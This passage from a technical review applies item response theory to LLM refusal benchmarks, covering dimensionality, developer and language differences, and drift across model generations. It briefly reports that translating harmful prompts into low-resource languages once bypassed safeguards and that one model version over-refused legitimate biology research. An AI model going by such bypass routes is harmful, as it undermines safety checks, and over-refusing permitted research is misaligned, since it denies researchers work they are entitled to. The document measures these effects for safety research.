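Real models seem to differ in how often they refuse requests on particular subjects. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined requests on which models disagreed strongly. It found that OpenAI's models gave more flat refusals about chemical risks, while Claude 4 Opus refused far more biological queries. The study attributes the biological refusals to Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, filters that work alongside the language model. A tendency to refuse requests in one domain can therefore belong to the product rather than to the language model inside it.

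### The HarmBench audit

Stewart and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether one propensity is enough. They used the results of 81 language models on 398 HarmBench prompts from HELM Safety. Two language models had scored every answer on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as safe only if both gave it the top score.

HarmBench sorts its prompts by type of request and by subject. It has 199 direct requests, 99 contextual requests (which come with a longer scenario) and 100 requests for copyrighted text. The subjects are seven harm domains: cybercrime, chemical and biological harm, copyright, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities and general harm.

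The researchers hid a random fifth of the responses, fitted each model to the rest and predicted the hidden ones, repeating this for five random splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the observed outcome, so lower is better. Always predicting the overall rate of safe answers, 67%, would give a log-loss of about 0.63. The last column below converts each log-loss to a typical probability, exp(−log-loss).

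| Model | Dimensions | Log-loss on hidden responses | Typical probability given to the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| Three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two-parameter, dimensions found from the data | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Rasch, one dimension per request type | 3 | 0.263 | 77% |
| Two-parameter, one dimension per request type | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
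| Two-parameter, one dimension per harm domain | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

The three-parameter model gives each prompt a minimum chance of a safe answer, no matter how permissive the language model is. It was the best one-dimensional model, but the model with three request types beat it in all five splits.

The figure of 0.470 deserves little weight. The Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so the two-parameter model should fit the training data at least as well. The published AIC values imply that it fitted far worse, which suggests that the software failed to find a good solution. The fairest comparison is between the two Rasch models, because they differ only in the number of dimensions. Adding dimensions lowers the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263, so unequal discrimination doesn't explain the need for more than one dimension.

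This rules out a single propensity for the whole of HarmBench, but it is weaker evidence that each harm domain has its own. The model with seven domains predicted only 0.003 better than the model with three request types, which is half the standard deviation between splits, and the three-type model had the better AIC and BIC.

### How much of the result is copyright?

The copyright category contains the same 100 prompts in both classifications, so no analysis of HarmBench can determine whether the type of request or the subject makes these prompts different. The three-type and seven-domain models also share their most distinctive dimension as a result.

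The estimated propensity for copyright requests generally correlates less with the other propensities than they do with each other. Direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, but copyright correlates at only 0.451 with direct requests and 0.603 with contextual ones. Among the seven domains, copyright correlates with the others at 0.34 to 0.64, while most other pairs correlate at about 0.65 to 0.85.

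Stewart and colleagues think the likely reason is memory. Whether a language model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorized the text in training. A model that tries and fails to recall a song may get the same score as one that declines, so part of what looks like a disposition to refuse may be an inability to comply. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. One test would be to check whether the safe answers to copyright prompts are refusals or failed attempts at recall.

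They repeated the analysis without the copyright prompts, comparing one dimension with separate dimensions for direct and contextual requests. Two dimensions still did better in all five splits, but the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. This reduction of 0.015 is about a quarter of the 0.064 reduction on the full set. The two reductions are only roughly comparable because the one-dimensional models were of different types, but most of the evidence against a single HarmBench scale appears to come from the copyright prompts.

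The remaining gain concerns how a request is presented, not its subject. No one has yet compared a model with one dimension to a model with six harm domains, leaving copyright out of both. Until someone does, the best evidence on whether cybercrime, misinformation and the other domains draw on separate propensities is the correlations of 0.65 to 0.85, which suggest that the propensities are distinct but closely related. Some of these correlations must be imprecise, because the smaller domains have only 22 and 25 prompts.

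### Do developers differ on particular prompts?

If a single propensity, θ, explains every response, two language models with the same θ should be equally likely to answer any given prompt safely, regardless of who built them. Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when their chances differ. Stewart and colleagues looked for DIF by comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models.

Their main method, the Mantel–Haenszel test, sorts the models into three bands by estimated θ and compares developers only within a band. Here is an invented result for one prompt.

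| Band of θ | OpenAI: safe / unsafe | Anthropic: safe / unsafe | OpenAI safe × Anthropic unsafe ÷ models in band | OpenAI unsafe × Anthropic safe ÷ models in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 14/12 = 1.17 | 2/12 = 0.17 |
| Middle | 6 / 2 | 1 / 3 | 18/12 = 1.50 | 2/12 = 0.17 |
| Low | 0 / 5 | 0 / 3 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing one column's total by the other's gives 2.67/0.33, an odds ratio of 8. The odds of a safe answer to this prompt are eight times as high for OpenAI's models as for Anthropic models of similar overall strictness.

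With 398 prompts, some large ratios will occur by chance. The researchers simulated 5,000 datasets in which the developer made no difference and recorded the most extreme result in each. They flagged a prompt only if its result in the real data exceeded 95% of those extremes. They also used a logistic regression that adjusts for θ directly instead of using bands.

| Models matched on | Flags, Mantel–Haenszel | Flags, logistic regression |
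|---|---|---|
| one overall propensity | 13 | 17 |
| propensity for the request type | 1 | 2 |
| propensity for the harm domain | 2 | 5 |

Matching on request type removes all but one of the 13 flags. Matching on harm domain leaves two Mantel–Haenszel flags, both in cybercrime, and five regression flags, four in cybercrime and one in misinformation.

The developers could still differ substantially despite the drop. Suppose Anthropic's models were one logit stricter than OpenAI's on every contextual request and equal on everything else. Matching on overall θ would leave a gap on every contextual prompt, and the largest gaps would be flagged. Matching on the propensity for contextual requests would remove these gaps, because that propensity is estimated from the same prompts and already contains the extra logit. The difference between the developers would then appear in their propensities instead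 of in particular prompts. Stewart and colleagues give the same caution about their own result.

Rijmen and De Boeck (2005), in *A Relation Between a Between-Item Multidimensional IRT Model and the Mixture Rasch*, proved that a model with one propensity per group of items is equivalent to a continuous mixture of Rasch models. Within each class of respondents, all items in a group shift in difficulty by the same amount. In their simulations, the equivalence also held with as few as two classes. Two developers with different domain weights could therefore produce what looks like an extra dimension, and we could not tell from the responses alone whether the cause was company policy or something more general about language models.

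The drop is less complete under a looser criterion that gives each prompt its own 5% cutoff. The Mantel–Haenszel test flagged 94 of the 398 prompts after matching on one propensity and 50 after matching on the request type, while about 20 should be flagged by chance. Part of the excess could arise because models from the same developer share training methods and are not independent respondents.

The same tests found no strict flags between models available only through their developers' services and models with openly released weights, although the first group answered safely 77.6% of the time and the second 50.7%. A large difference in average strictness is not DIF if it is about the same on every prompt.

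### Eight benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied dimensions across benchmarks instead of within one. They used the 134 language models, from a pool of up to 192, that had complete scores on all eight benchmarks. They estimated each model's position on each benchmark separately, then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could produce the correlations between these eight positions.

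One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers interpret the three as follows.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the answers were scored |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | a text-similarity score; a classifier |
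| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | matching of stock phrases |

Refusal strictness is the factor closest to refusal propensity. Positions on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answers instead of refusals. If every refusal is coded as 1, all three correlations are strongly positive. One propensity therefore largely describes refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, at least across these benchmarks.

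The other two factors are harder to interpret. Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests, yet it shares a factor with a test of truthfulness, and strictness and truthfulness are almost uncorrelated (0.01). The scoring methods in the last column of the table may explain these groupings. All four benchmarks scored by language models belong to one factor, and the only two scored by phrase matching form another. Phrase matching detects a conventional apology but can miss a polite redirection, so the contextual harm factor might partly reflect how models phrase their refusals. Scoring every answer with the same judge would show whether the factors remain. The HarmBench audit does not have this problem, because the same two judges scored all its prompts.

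The number of factors is also uncertain. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted multidimensional models directly to the 5,055 prompts, the log-likelihood of held-out language models improved by 14,718 with a second dimension, 6,794 with a third and 2,286 with a fourth. The two-dimensional model had the best BIC. They conclude firmly that there are at least two dimensions and treat the third as additional structure.

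None of these dimensions is a harm domain. Each benchmark of harmful requests mixes many subjects, and the analysis has no separate factor for cybercrime or weapons. The correlation of 0.89 between two such benchmarks shows that overall strictness carries over from one set of requests to another, but mixing subjects can hide differences between them.

The rejection of equal discrimination, described earlier, matters here because unequal discrimination can look like a domain weight that varies with θ. AIC supported the rejection, but by BIC, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily, the Rasch model was better on seven of the eight benchmarks. Anyone who finds that a domain weight differs between models should therefore check whether letting discrimination vary by domain explains the difference equally well.

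### Why another study found one dimension

Some analyses find several dimensions, but Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found one dominant dimension in MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation lies along one dimension, and the first was 7.37 times the second.

Much of the disagreement comes from using different criteria. Zhang and colleagues accepted a single scale if the ratio exceeded 3. A ratio that high shows that the first dimension is much larger than the second, but the second may still matter. The HarmBench audit used prediction of hidden responses, which can detect a small second dimension even when the first is large.

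A benchmark can pass this test even when its propensities correlate at well below 1, as HarmBench's correlations illustrate. The correlation matrix for direct, contextual and copyright requests has eigenvalues of 2.24, 0.57 and 0.19. The ratio of the first two is 3.9, so HarmBench would count as one-dimensional under the rule. Without copyright, the correlation of 0.785 between direct and contextual requests gives eigenvalues of 1.785 and 0.215, a ratio of 8.3. These ratios are not strictly comparable with one calculated from raw responses, which contain more noise.

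The content of the benchmarks probably matters too. MultiJail's 18 harm categories do not include copyright, which stands apart from the other categories in HarmBench, and MultiJail has no harmless prompts to test over-refusal and no test of truthfulness. The ratio was only 3.31 on XSafety, a second multilingual benchmark that also includes attempts to divert a model from its instructions. But noise could also explain that drop. The researchers collected ten answers to each MultiJail prompt and only one to each XSafety prompt. In their simulation of a single true dimension, that dimension's share of the variance rose from 24% with one answer per prompt to 73% with ten.

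Another weakness is that the 61 "models" in the MultiJail analysis are 16 language models at up to four sampling settings each. Variants of the same model had almost identical positions, with an average standard deviation of 0.035. Copying every respondent exactly would leave the correlations between prompts, and therefore the eigenvalue ratio, unchanged, but it would make the ratio look more precise than it is. Zhang and colleagues refitted their model to the 16 base models and found almost the same ranking by θ. This shows that the order is stable if a single scale is assumed, but it does not show that one scale is enough.

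The mix of developers may have strengthened the first, general dimension, because a group of models that is more permissive about nearly everything makes that dimension larger. Grok models made up 16 of the 61 configurations, and their rate of unsafe answers reached 28%, compared with at most 12% for any other developer's models. But the HarmBench pool also combined strict and permissive groups and still needed more than one dimension, so the mix can't be the whole explanation.

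Two further checks on the MultiJail data gave conflicting results. If every harm category had one fixed weight and prompts discriminated equally, all models would rank the categories in the same order, apart from noise. Kendall's W (0 is no agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.465. That is an average rank correlation of about 0.46 between pairs of configurations, and the near-copies can only have raised it. The models agreed that requests for personal information were the easiest to refuse, but disagreed widely about animal abuse, fraud and harassment.

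On the other hand, once the single scale was taken into account, responses to prompts in the same category were barely more correlated than responses to prompts in different categories (0.027 compared with 0.004). Strong category-specific propensities should have produced a larger difference. The models answered most categories safely about 90% of the time, so small differences, or differences in discrimination, could reorder the categories without a large extra dimension.

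Zhang and colleagues also cite research that found a single direction in a language model's internal state controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) complicate this finding in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They examined three open models and 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. Each kind had its own direction, but strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced.

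This evidence can't show how many dimensions an item response model needs, because the dimensions describe differences between language models. If every language model had a single refusal mechanism, but each developer made it more sensitive to different subjects, the response matrix would still have several dimensions. One dimension would describe the differences even if the models had a separate mechanism for every domain, as long as each developer strengthened all of them together.

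### What a single domain weight can mean

If one dimension is enough, as it may nearly be for MultiJail, a domain weight is easiest to interpret. A weight of 0.5 for cybercrime adds 0.5 to a prompt's difficulty for every language model, including those outside the sample.

If the domains have separate but correlated propensities, a domain's weight is only an average over the models in the sample. Suppose the propensities have a standard deviation of 1.5 and correlate at 0.75, which is in the middle of the range for HarmBench's domains other than copyright. The cybercrime weight then has a standard deviation of 1.06 between models. If its average is 0.5, it would be negative for about 32% of models, meaning they would refuse cybercrime prompts more readily than prompts in the comparison domain. Replacing a few developers' models in the sample could change the average considerably.

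The number of language models then limits how precisely the weight can be estimated. With the same standard deviation of 1.06, the standard error is at least 0.19 for 30 models and 0.53 for four. The small effect of harm category that Ford and colleagues found is also an average over their four models, so category could still have a large effect on individual models if those effects were in opposite directions and cancelled.

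An analyst with few models can still check for this without estimating 28 variances and correlations. A cheaper formula adds one random effect for each combination of language model and domain:

refusal ~ domain + (1 | language_model) + (1 | language_model:domain) + (1 | prompt)

This adds one variance parameter. If the general propensity has variance 1.7 and the added effect has variance 0.5, any two domains correlate at 1.7/(1.7 + 0.5), or 0.77. This simplifies by assuming the same correlation for every pair of domains, which is wrong for copyright but tolerable for HarmBench's other domains.

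A single weight for copyright on a refusal scale has no clear meaning, because whether a model reproduces a text may depend as much on whether it remembers the text as on whether it refuses. Copyright prompts need their own scale, or a judge that distinguishes declining to reproduce a text from failing to recall it.

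## Do the feature weights hold across models and languages?

A feature weight estimated on one group of language models applies to another only if the prompts work the same way in both, a condition psychometricians call measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people, quotes the standard definition that among respondents with the same value of the trait, the distribution of responses must not depend on the group. For refusal, this means no prompt may show differential item functioning between developers or generations of models.

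Groups can share a set of feature weights even if single prompts differ in difficulty between them, as long as the differences average out among prompts with the same features. To check this, an analyst can fit the Rasch model to each group separately and plot each prompt's difficulty in one group against its difficulty in the other.

| Pattern in the plot | What differs between the groups |
|---|---|
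| All prompts lie on the 45-degree line | nothing |
| All prompts lie the same distance from the line | only the average propensity |
| The points form a steeper or flatter line | how sharply prompts discriminate, or how widely propensities vary |
| Prompts that share a feature lie off the line together | the weight of that feature |
| A few unrelated prompts lie off the line | those prompts alone |

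Role-play has a different weight in Spanish than in English: its effect is smaller, with an odds ratio of 0.45 relative to its effect in English. Stewart and colleagues found that closer matching removed most of the gaps between OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench, which had first looked like differences on single prompts.

### One term for each source of difference

Language is the prompt feature that researchers have modelled most fully, helped by translated benchmarks that pair every request with every language. Zhang and colleagues built their analysis of MultiJail on a multi-group version of the two-parameter model:

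P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (b_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]))

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_j | propensity of language model j to respond safely in English |
| δ_jL | shift in that model's propensity in language L |
| b_i | difficulty of prompt i in English |
| γ_L | overall difficulty of language L |
| τ_iL | what is left over for prompt i in language L |
| a_i | discrimination of prompt i, the same in every language |

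In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. A safe response here is a refusal, possibly with some general information, so b has the same sign as refusal difficulty. Suppose a model has θ = 1 and a prompt has b = −1 and a = 1. The example below uses invented numbers and adds one term at a time.

| | θ + δ | b + γ + τ | Chance of a safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 1.0 | −1.0 | 88% |
| The language is harder overall (γ = 0.3) | 1.0 | −0.7 | 85% |
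| The model is more permissive in it (δ = −0.4) | 0.6 | −0.7 | 79% |
| The prompt has its own gap (τ = 0.9) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 60% |

The feature weight of language L for model j is γ_L − δ_jL, which makes it a random weight of the kind described earlier. The gap τ_iL is differential item functioning between languages. If every δ and τ were zero, each language would have a single weight that held for all models and prompts. With equal discriminations, a close relative of this model in lme4 is

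refusal ~ language + (1 + language | language_model) + (1 | prompt) + (1 | prompt:language)

Giving each prompt one discrimination for all languages is a strong assumption. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of 11 translations of a maths test, using results from 102 language models. Kendall's W, which measures how similar the question rankings were across languages, was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. Refusals may behave differently from maths answers, but if they behave similarly, part of what appears as δ or τ is a difference in discrimination.

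### Anchor prompts and the shrinkage prior

The responses alone cannot separate γ from τ, because adding 0.5 to a language's γ and subtracting 0.5 from all its τ values leaves every prediction unchanged. A hard language therefore looks the same as an average one in which every prompt has a gap.

Testing companies solve the same problem with anchor items, questions that they assume work equally well in both groups. Zhang and colleagues first discarded prompts with safe rates below 5% or above 95%. They then compared each remaining prompt's parameters in English with those in every other language, using Lord's chi-square statistic, and kept the 40 prompts whose parameters changed least as anchors. They gave τ a narrow normal prior around zero for these anchors instead of fixing it at zero.

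The gaps for the other 275 prompts had a horseshoe prior, which suits a benchmark where most translations work and a few fail badly. This prior puts most of its weight very near zero but has long tails, so it shrinks small, uncertain gaps almost to nothing and leaves a few large, well-supported ones nearly intact. A normal prior would shrink large gaps in proportion to their size.

The anchors are better than the alternatives but still show signs of differential functioning across languages. Conventional selection procedures either found no prompt that was stable in all ten languages or, without the filter on safe rates, chose prompts that left γ and the average τ almost perfectly confounded (a correlation of 0.94). A second test for differential functioning flagged the chosen anchors in an average of 3.0 of nine languages, compared with 5.6 for the other candidates.

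Zhang and colleagues also simulated data in which they knew which prompts had gaps. When the gaps resembled those in the real data and affected half of the prompts, 27% of the chosen anchors were bad, compared with 50% for a random choice. When half of the prompts had gaps that all pointed the same way, 60% were bad, which is worse than chance. This failure is hard to avoid because, when half of the prompts move together relative to the other half, it is impossible to tell from the responses which half moved.

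Anchors also don't separate γ from δ, because adding the same amount to a language's γ and to every model's δ in that language cancels out. The average δ outside English was −0.26, so the general effect of language is split between γ and δ, and the published γ alone is not an average language weight. The lme4 formula avoids this by forcing the random effects to average zero, which puts the whole average into the language coefficient.

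### English as the least safe language

MultiJail contains 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. Zhang and colleagues gave all 3,150 versions to 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, ten times each, for about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 labeled each response safe or unsafe. In a sample of 300, its labels matched those of two human evaluators 93% and 97% of the time. Agreement corrected for chance averaged 0.96 in English but about 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese. These per-language figures are rough because each is based on 30 responses, but any language-specific judging error would affect the estimated language terms.

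Earlier work suggested that failures would be most common in low-resource languages, for which little training text exists. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a 2023 study found that translating unsafe English prompts into such languages raised their success rate against one model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. The original MultiJail study found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as those in high-resource languages.

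In the new data, English was the least safe language overall. It was the least safe for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. If the ten languages were equally safe, English would rank last for about six configurations by chance. The share is about the same when each model is counted only once (6 of 16).

The pattern comes mainly from Grok, whose models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones, making the Bengali versions about 0.7 logits easier to refuse. The unsafe rate fell from 35.4% in English to 18.8% in Bengali for configurations without step-by-step reasoning, and from 10.0% to 6.8% for those with it. DeepSeek's reversal matters less because its overall unsafe rate was only about 3%. GPT models often showed the conventional pattern, failing most in Swahili or Javanese.

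The reversal remained after Zhang and colleagues removed replies that showed incomprehension, so Grok's failure to understand some Bengali prompts does not seem to fully explain it. With those replies removed, Grok's unsafe rate was 22.3% in English and between 12.5% and 16.1% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The prompts were written in English, which could make the English versions more effective, but this would not explain why only some model families show the reversal.

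Nine refits, each with a different reference language, tested whether the result depends on treating English as the baseline. English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations. The prompt gaps were less stable. The lists of the 100 largest gaps for two reference languages shared about 55 entries on average. That is far more than chance would produce, but the differences are a reason to look at the prompt before interpreting any single gap.

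### Which prompts change in translation?

The size of τ varied mostly from prompt to prompt, and language and harm category together explained 8.2% of its variance. Even after allowing for each language's overall effect, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder to refuse in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

Zhang and colleagues found a concentration of theft and weapons entries among the 100 largest positive gaps. They suggest that language models transfer physical concepts between languages less reliably than abstract ones. The average gap was 4.0 for the 18 theft entries and 2.7 for the 16 weapons entries. But the theft result depends heavily on one prompt, about hot-wiring a car, which produced seven of the 15 largest gaps in the study, each in a different language. Without those seven, the theft average falls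 to about 2.1, below most other categories and below weapons, where the result does not depend on that prompt.

Mistranslation explains at least part of the car prompt's behaviour, because the Bengali version is a question about how to warm up a car. Native speakers of Bengali, Chinese and Thai rated 945 translations and found problems in 11%, including 40 that were poor or unintelligible. Six of those 40 were among the prompts with the most extreme gaps, where about two would be expected by chance. The six include the car prompt and one in which a question about drugging a drink became a question about secretly drinking it.

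These errors tend to make the request milder, so a model that answers it may be behaving sensibly. But the judge's rubric had no score for a harmless answer to a harmless question, so such an answer could count as unsafe. A large positive τ can therefore occur even when the model has no weakness.

Across all prompts, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variance in τ. The correlations were around −0.10 with automatic quality scores and −0.01 with native speakers' ratings. A handful of bad translations can still produce most of the extreme gaps without affecting the general pattern.

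Cultural differences may explain some of the rest. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers. But they did not check prompts with small gaps, which might contain just as many mismatches.

### Predicting responses for a new language or model family

Zhang and colleagues tested the model by hiding part of the data and predicting it. The figures are AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing.

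| Hidden data | Full model | Without τ | Best simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the responses | 0.939 | 0.887 | 0.894 (rate for that prompt in that language) |
| One whole language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.701 (the model's average rate) |
| One whole model family | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 (rate for that prompt in that language) |

The random test is the easiest, because the training data usually include the same language model's response to the same prompt at another sampling setting. For a new language, τ can't be estimated because there are no responses in that language. The score of 0.875 on the new-language test is good, but the study didn't compare it with the most natural baseline, the prompt's average rate in the other nine languages.

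Predicting how a new model family will respond comes closest to testing whether the weights hold across models. On this test, the item response model did worse than an average of the other families' responses to each translated prompt. τ is still worth keeping because it improved the predictions for every held-out family, which means that at least some prompt gaps are common to all developers.

### The reversal on a second benchmark

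The replication used 3,080 prompts from XSafety, again in ten languages, six of them new. English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations, the same number as before, but eight Grok configurations had left this group and eight GPT configurations had joined it.

Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the reversal is not limited to Grok on MultiJail, and the total count supports them. But the switch also means that a model family's language weight depends on the prompts. A weight estimated for GPT models on MultiJail would have had the wrong sign for many GPT models on XSafety. The categories with the largest gaps also changed, from theft and weapons on MultiJail to unsafe instructions and goal hijacking (attempts to divert a model from its task) on XSafety. Some of the switching may be chance, since there was only one response per prompt.

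In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on framing. They gave 14 models adversarial requests about security threats in English and Korean. On a 100-point scale of harmfulness, the answers scored 10.2 points lower in Korean. When the researchers removed the role-plays and other disguises and asked for the same things directly, Korean still reduced harm slightly for models from closed developers but increased it for open models. Language and framing therefore interact, and an item response model with one additive weight for each would describe the open models badly.

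### When the average hides opposite effects

An average language weight, like a domain weight, depends on which models are sampled. If the MultiJail study had included fewer Grok models, it would have found English safer relative to Bengali than it did.

Lee and colleagues reran MultiJail on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. Across the models, 24.5% of answers in low-resource languages were unsafe, compared with 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference of about 0.1 logits. For nine of the 13 models, the gap was at most 1.5 percentage points in either direction. Three others accounted for almost all of the average gap: Mistral Large 3 (8.8 points), EXAONE 3.5-7.8B (9.4) and Llama 3.1-8B (17.4). A language weight of 0.1 would be too small for these three and have the wrong sign for the seven models that were slightly safer in low-resource languages.

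The effect of language also varies across other recent studies because they test different models. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models such as Qwen2.5-7B refused harmful prompts less often in lower-resource languages, even though their internal states still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) translated parts of prompts and found that the choice of language made a larger difference for a Mistral model than for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% in every configuration, a gap of 1.7 logits but only about four answers out of 190.

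Studies would prevent most of these misreadings by reporting the standard deviation of the weight between models, or a separate weight for each model family. Both options require testing several models per family, rather than one model at several sampling settings.

### Does a weight survive the next generation?

If a new release is stricter or more permissive than its predecessor about everything, θ changes but the feature weights remain usable. A feature's old weight is wrong if the new release responds differently to that feature.

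Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, provide the clearest example of a changed weight. They gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to two generations of models from four developers. Half were text only, and each of these had a counterpart with an image. The contrasts below between text and image come from a mixed model of 82,256 human harm ratings, with random effects for prompts and raters. A positive value means the text-only version drew more harmful answers.

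| Developer | Older model | Weight of text only | Newer model | Weight of text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | +2.10 | GPT-5 | −0.05 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | +1.06 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.09 |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | +0.16 | Pixtral Large | +0.53 |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | −0.75 | Qwen Omni | −0.07 |

Removing the image multiplied the odds of a more harmful rating by about eight for GPT-4o but made no difference for GPT-5. The average weight fell from 0.64 to 0.13 between model generations, though Mistral's rose. Different people rated the two generations, but this matters little because each contrast compares ratings from the same group of raters. Incomplete convergence of the fit is a bigger concern because it makes the exact values uncertain. The ratings also measure harm rather than refusal, and the newer GPT and Claude models gave fewer outright refusals.

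Weidener and colleagues gave three successive versions of Claude Opus the same 141 biology prompts, and counted a prompt as refused if most of a model's five responses to it were refusals. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 refused exactly the same prompts. Version 4.7 refused all of those and 23 more. They describe the change as more over-refusal of legitimate research, with no gain in detecting harm.

That looks like a smaller severity weight, but a higher θ could explain it equally well. Opus 4.5 already refused 92% of the borderline prompts and all of the dual-use ones, so nearly all the prompts a stricter model could start refusing were benign. Distinguishing these explanations would require dangerous prompts that the older versions still answered.

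Broader comparisons of generations give mixed results. *The Moving Target* (2026) tracked open chat models on a set of trust benchmarks and found that scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points between successive generations, compared with about 2 expected from sampling noise. Nearly half of the changes were for the worse. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found more stability in open models. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 6.6% to 8.6% between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and refusal rates for Qwen models stayed low throughout. That study covered few generations per family, and its models are now old. Both studies compare overall scores, so they give information about θ but very little about the weights.

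A model's behaviour can change under the same name. Marshall and colleagues ran four models on their biology prompts in May 2026 and again in July. Some prompts changed from refused to answered or the reverse, and the net change varied by theme. A domain weight can therefore go out of date without an announced release, so a study should record the dates of its runs as well as the models' names.

No one appears to have refitted the full multi-group model to newer language models, or to have estimated severity, wording and role-play weights on two generations with the same prompts. An analyst could do so by adding the generation as a feature of the language model and letting it interact with the prompt features:

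refusal ~ (severity + explicit + roleplay) * generation + (1 + severity + explicit + roleplay | language_model) + (1 | prompt) + (1 | prompt:generation)

The coefficient for generation measures the overall change in strictness, and its interactions with the features measure how the feature weights change. The model needs random weights because, without them, differences between a few particular models could be mistaken for a difference between generations.

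A less demanding check needs only one new model and prompts with known difficulties. Person-fit statistics compare a respondent's pattern of answers with the pattern expected at its estimated θ. A model that refuses many hard-to-refuse prompts but answers easy-to-refuse ones gets a poor fit, even if its total number of refusals is ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used these statistics on HarmBench to detect models instructed to be more cautious on only some prompts. They caught at least 80% of these cases, with a threshold that also flagged 10% of normal models. A model that is equally stricter about everything should pass, which is appropriate because the old weights would still fit it.

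## How well can features predict the refusal of a new prompt, and how much data does that take?

Prompt features are most useful for prompts that no language model has answered yet. Once several models have answered a prompt, their responses show how hard it is to refuse, and the features add little. A fair test of the features therefore needs new prompts, which most published tests of item response models don't use.

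### Filling gaps and predicting new prompts

An analyst can test any model by hiding part of the response matrix and using the model to predict it. The hidden part determines what the test measures.

| | Language models in the training data | New language models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the training data | b comes from other models' responses | b is known, and θ needs a few answers from the new model |
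| New prompts | b has to come from the features | b has to come from the features, and θ needs a few answers |

When Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the HarmBench responses, each prompt still had about 65 responses from other language models, enough to estimate b without any features. The low log-losses in that audit therefore show how well a set of dimensions describes known prompts. Bulut's held-out coding runs also used known tasks, and the prompts in the MultiJail study's held-out languages were translations of known requests.

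To test the features, the analyst has to hold out whole prompts. With 500 prompts, the analyst would fit the explanatory model to 400 of them to estimate the feature weights and a θ for each language model. The weights and the design matrix then give a predicted difficulty for each of the other 100 prompts, and the analyst compares the predicted chances of refusal with whether the language models refused. Repeating this five times, with a different 100 held out each time, tests every prompt once.

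The predicted chance has to allow for the residual, which the approximation used earlier for shrunken weights can do:

P(refusal) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − predicted b) / √(1 + 0.35 × residual item variance)))

If a model has θ = 3 and a new prompt has a predicted b of 0, with a residual item variance of 1.8, the chance of refusal is 91%. The plain Rasch equation would give 95%, which is too high because it ignores the residual variance.

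The result means little without comparisons. The simplest baseline gives every new prompt the same b, so that only θ affects the prediction. A text-embedding model is a stronger baseline. An upper benchmark uses the responses of half the language models to estimate b for the new prompts, then predicts how the other half will respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-loss is 0.55 with a constant b, 0.50 with the coded features and 0.42 with difficulties estimated from responses. The features then close 0.05 of the 0.13 gap between the constant b and the estimated difficulties, or 38%.

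The analyst has to keep related prompts in the same set when splitting the data. If the plain version of a request is in the training set and the role-play version is in the test set, a flexible model can base its prediction for the second on the result for the first. Prompts from one benchmark also share a style, so a stricter test holds out an entire benchmark.

### Predicting difficulty from the text

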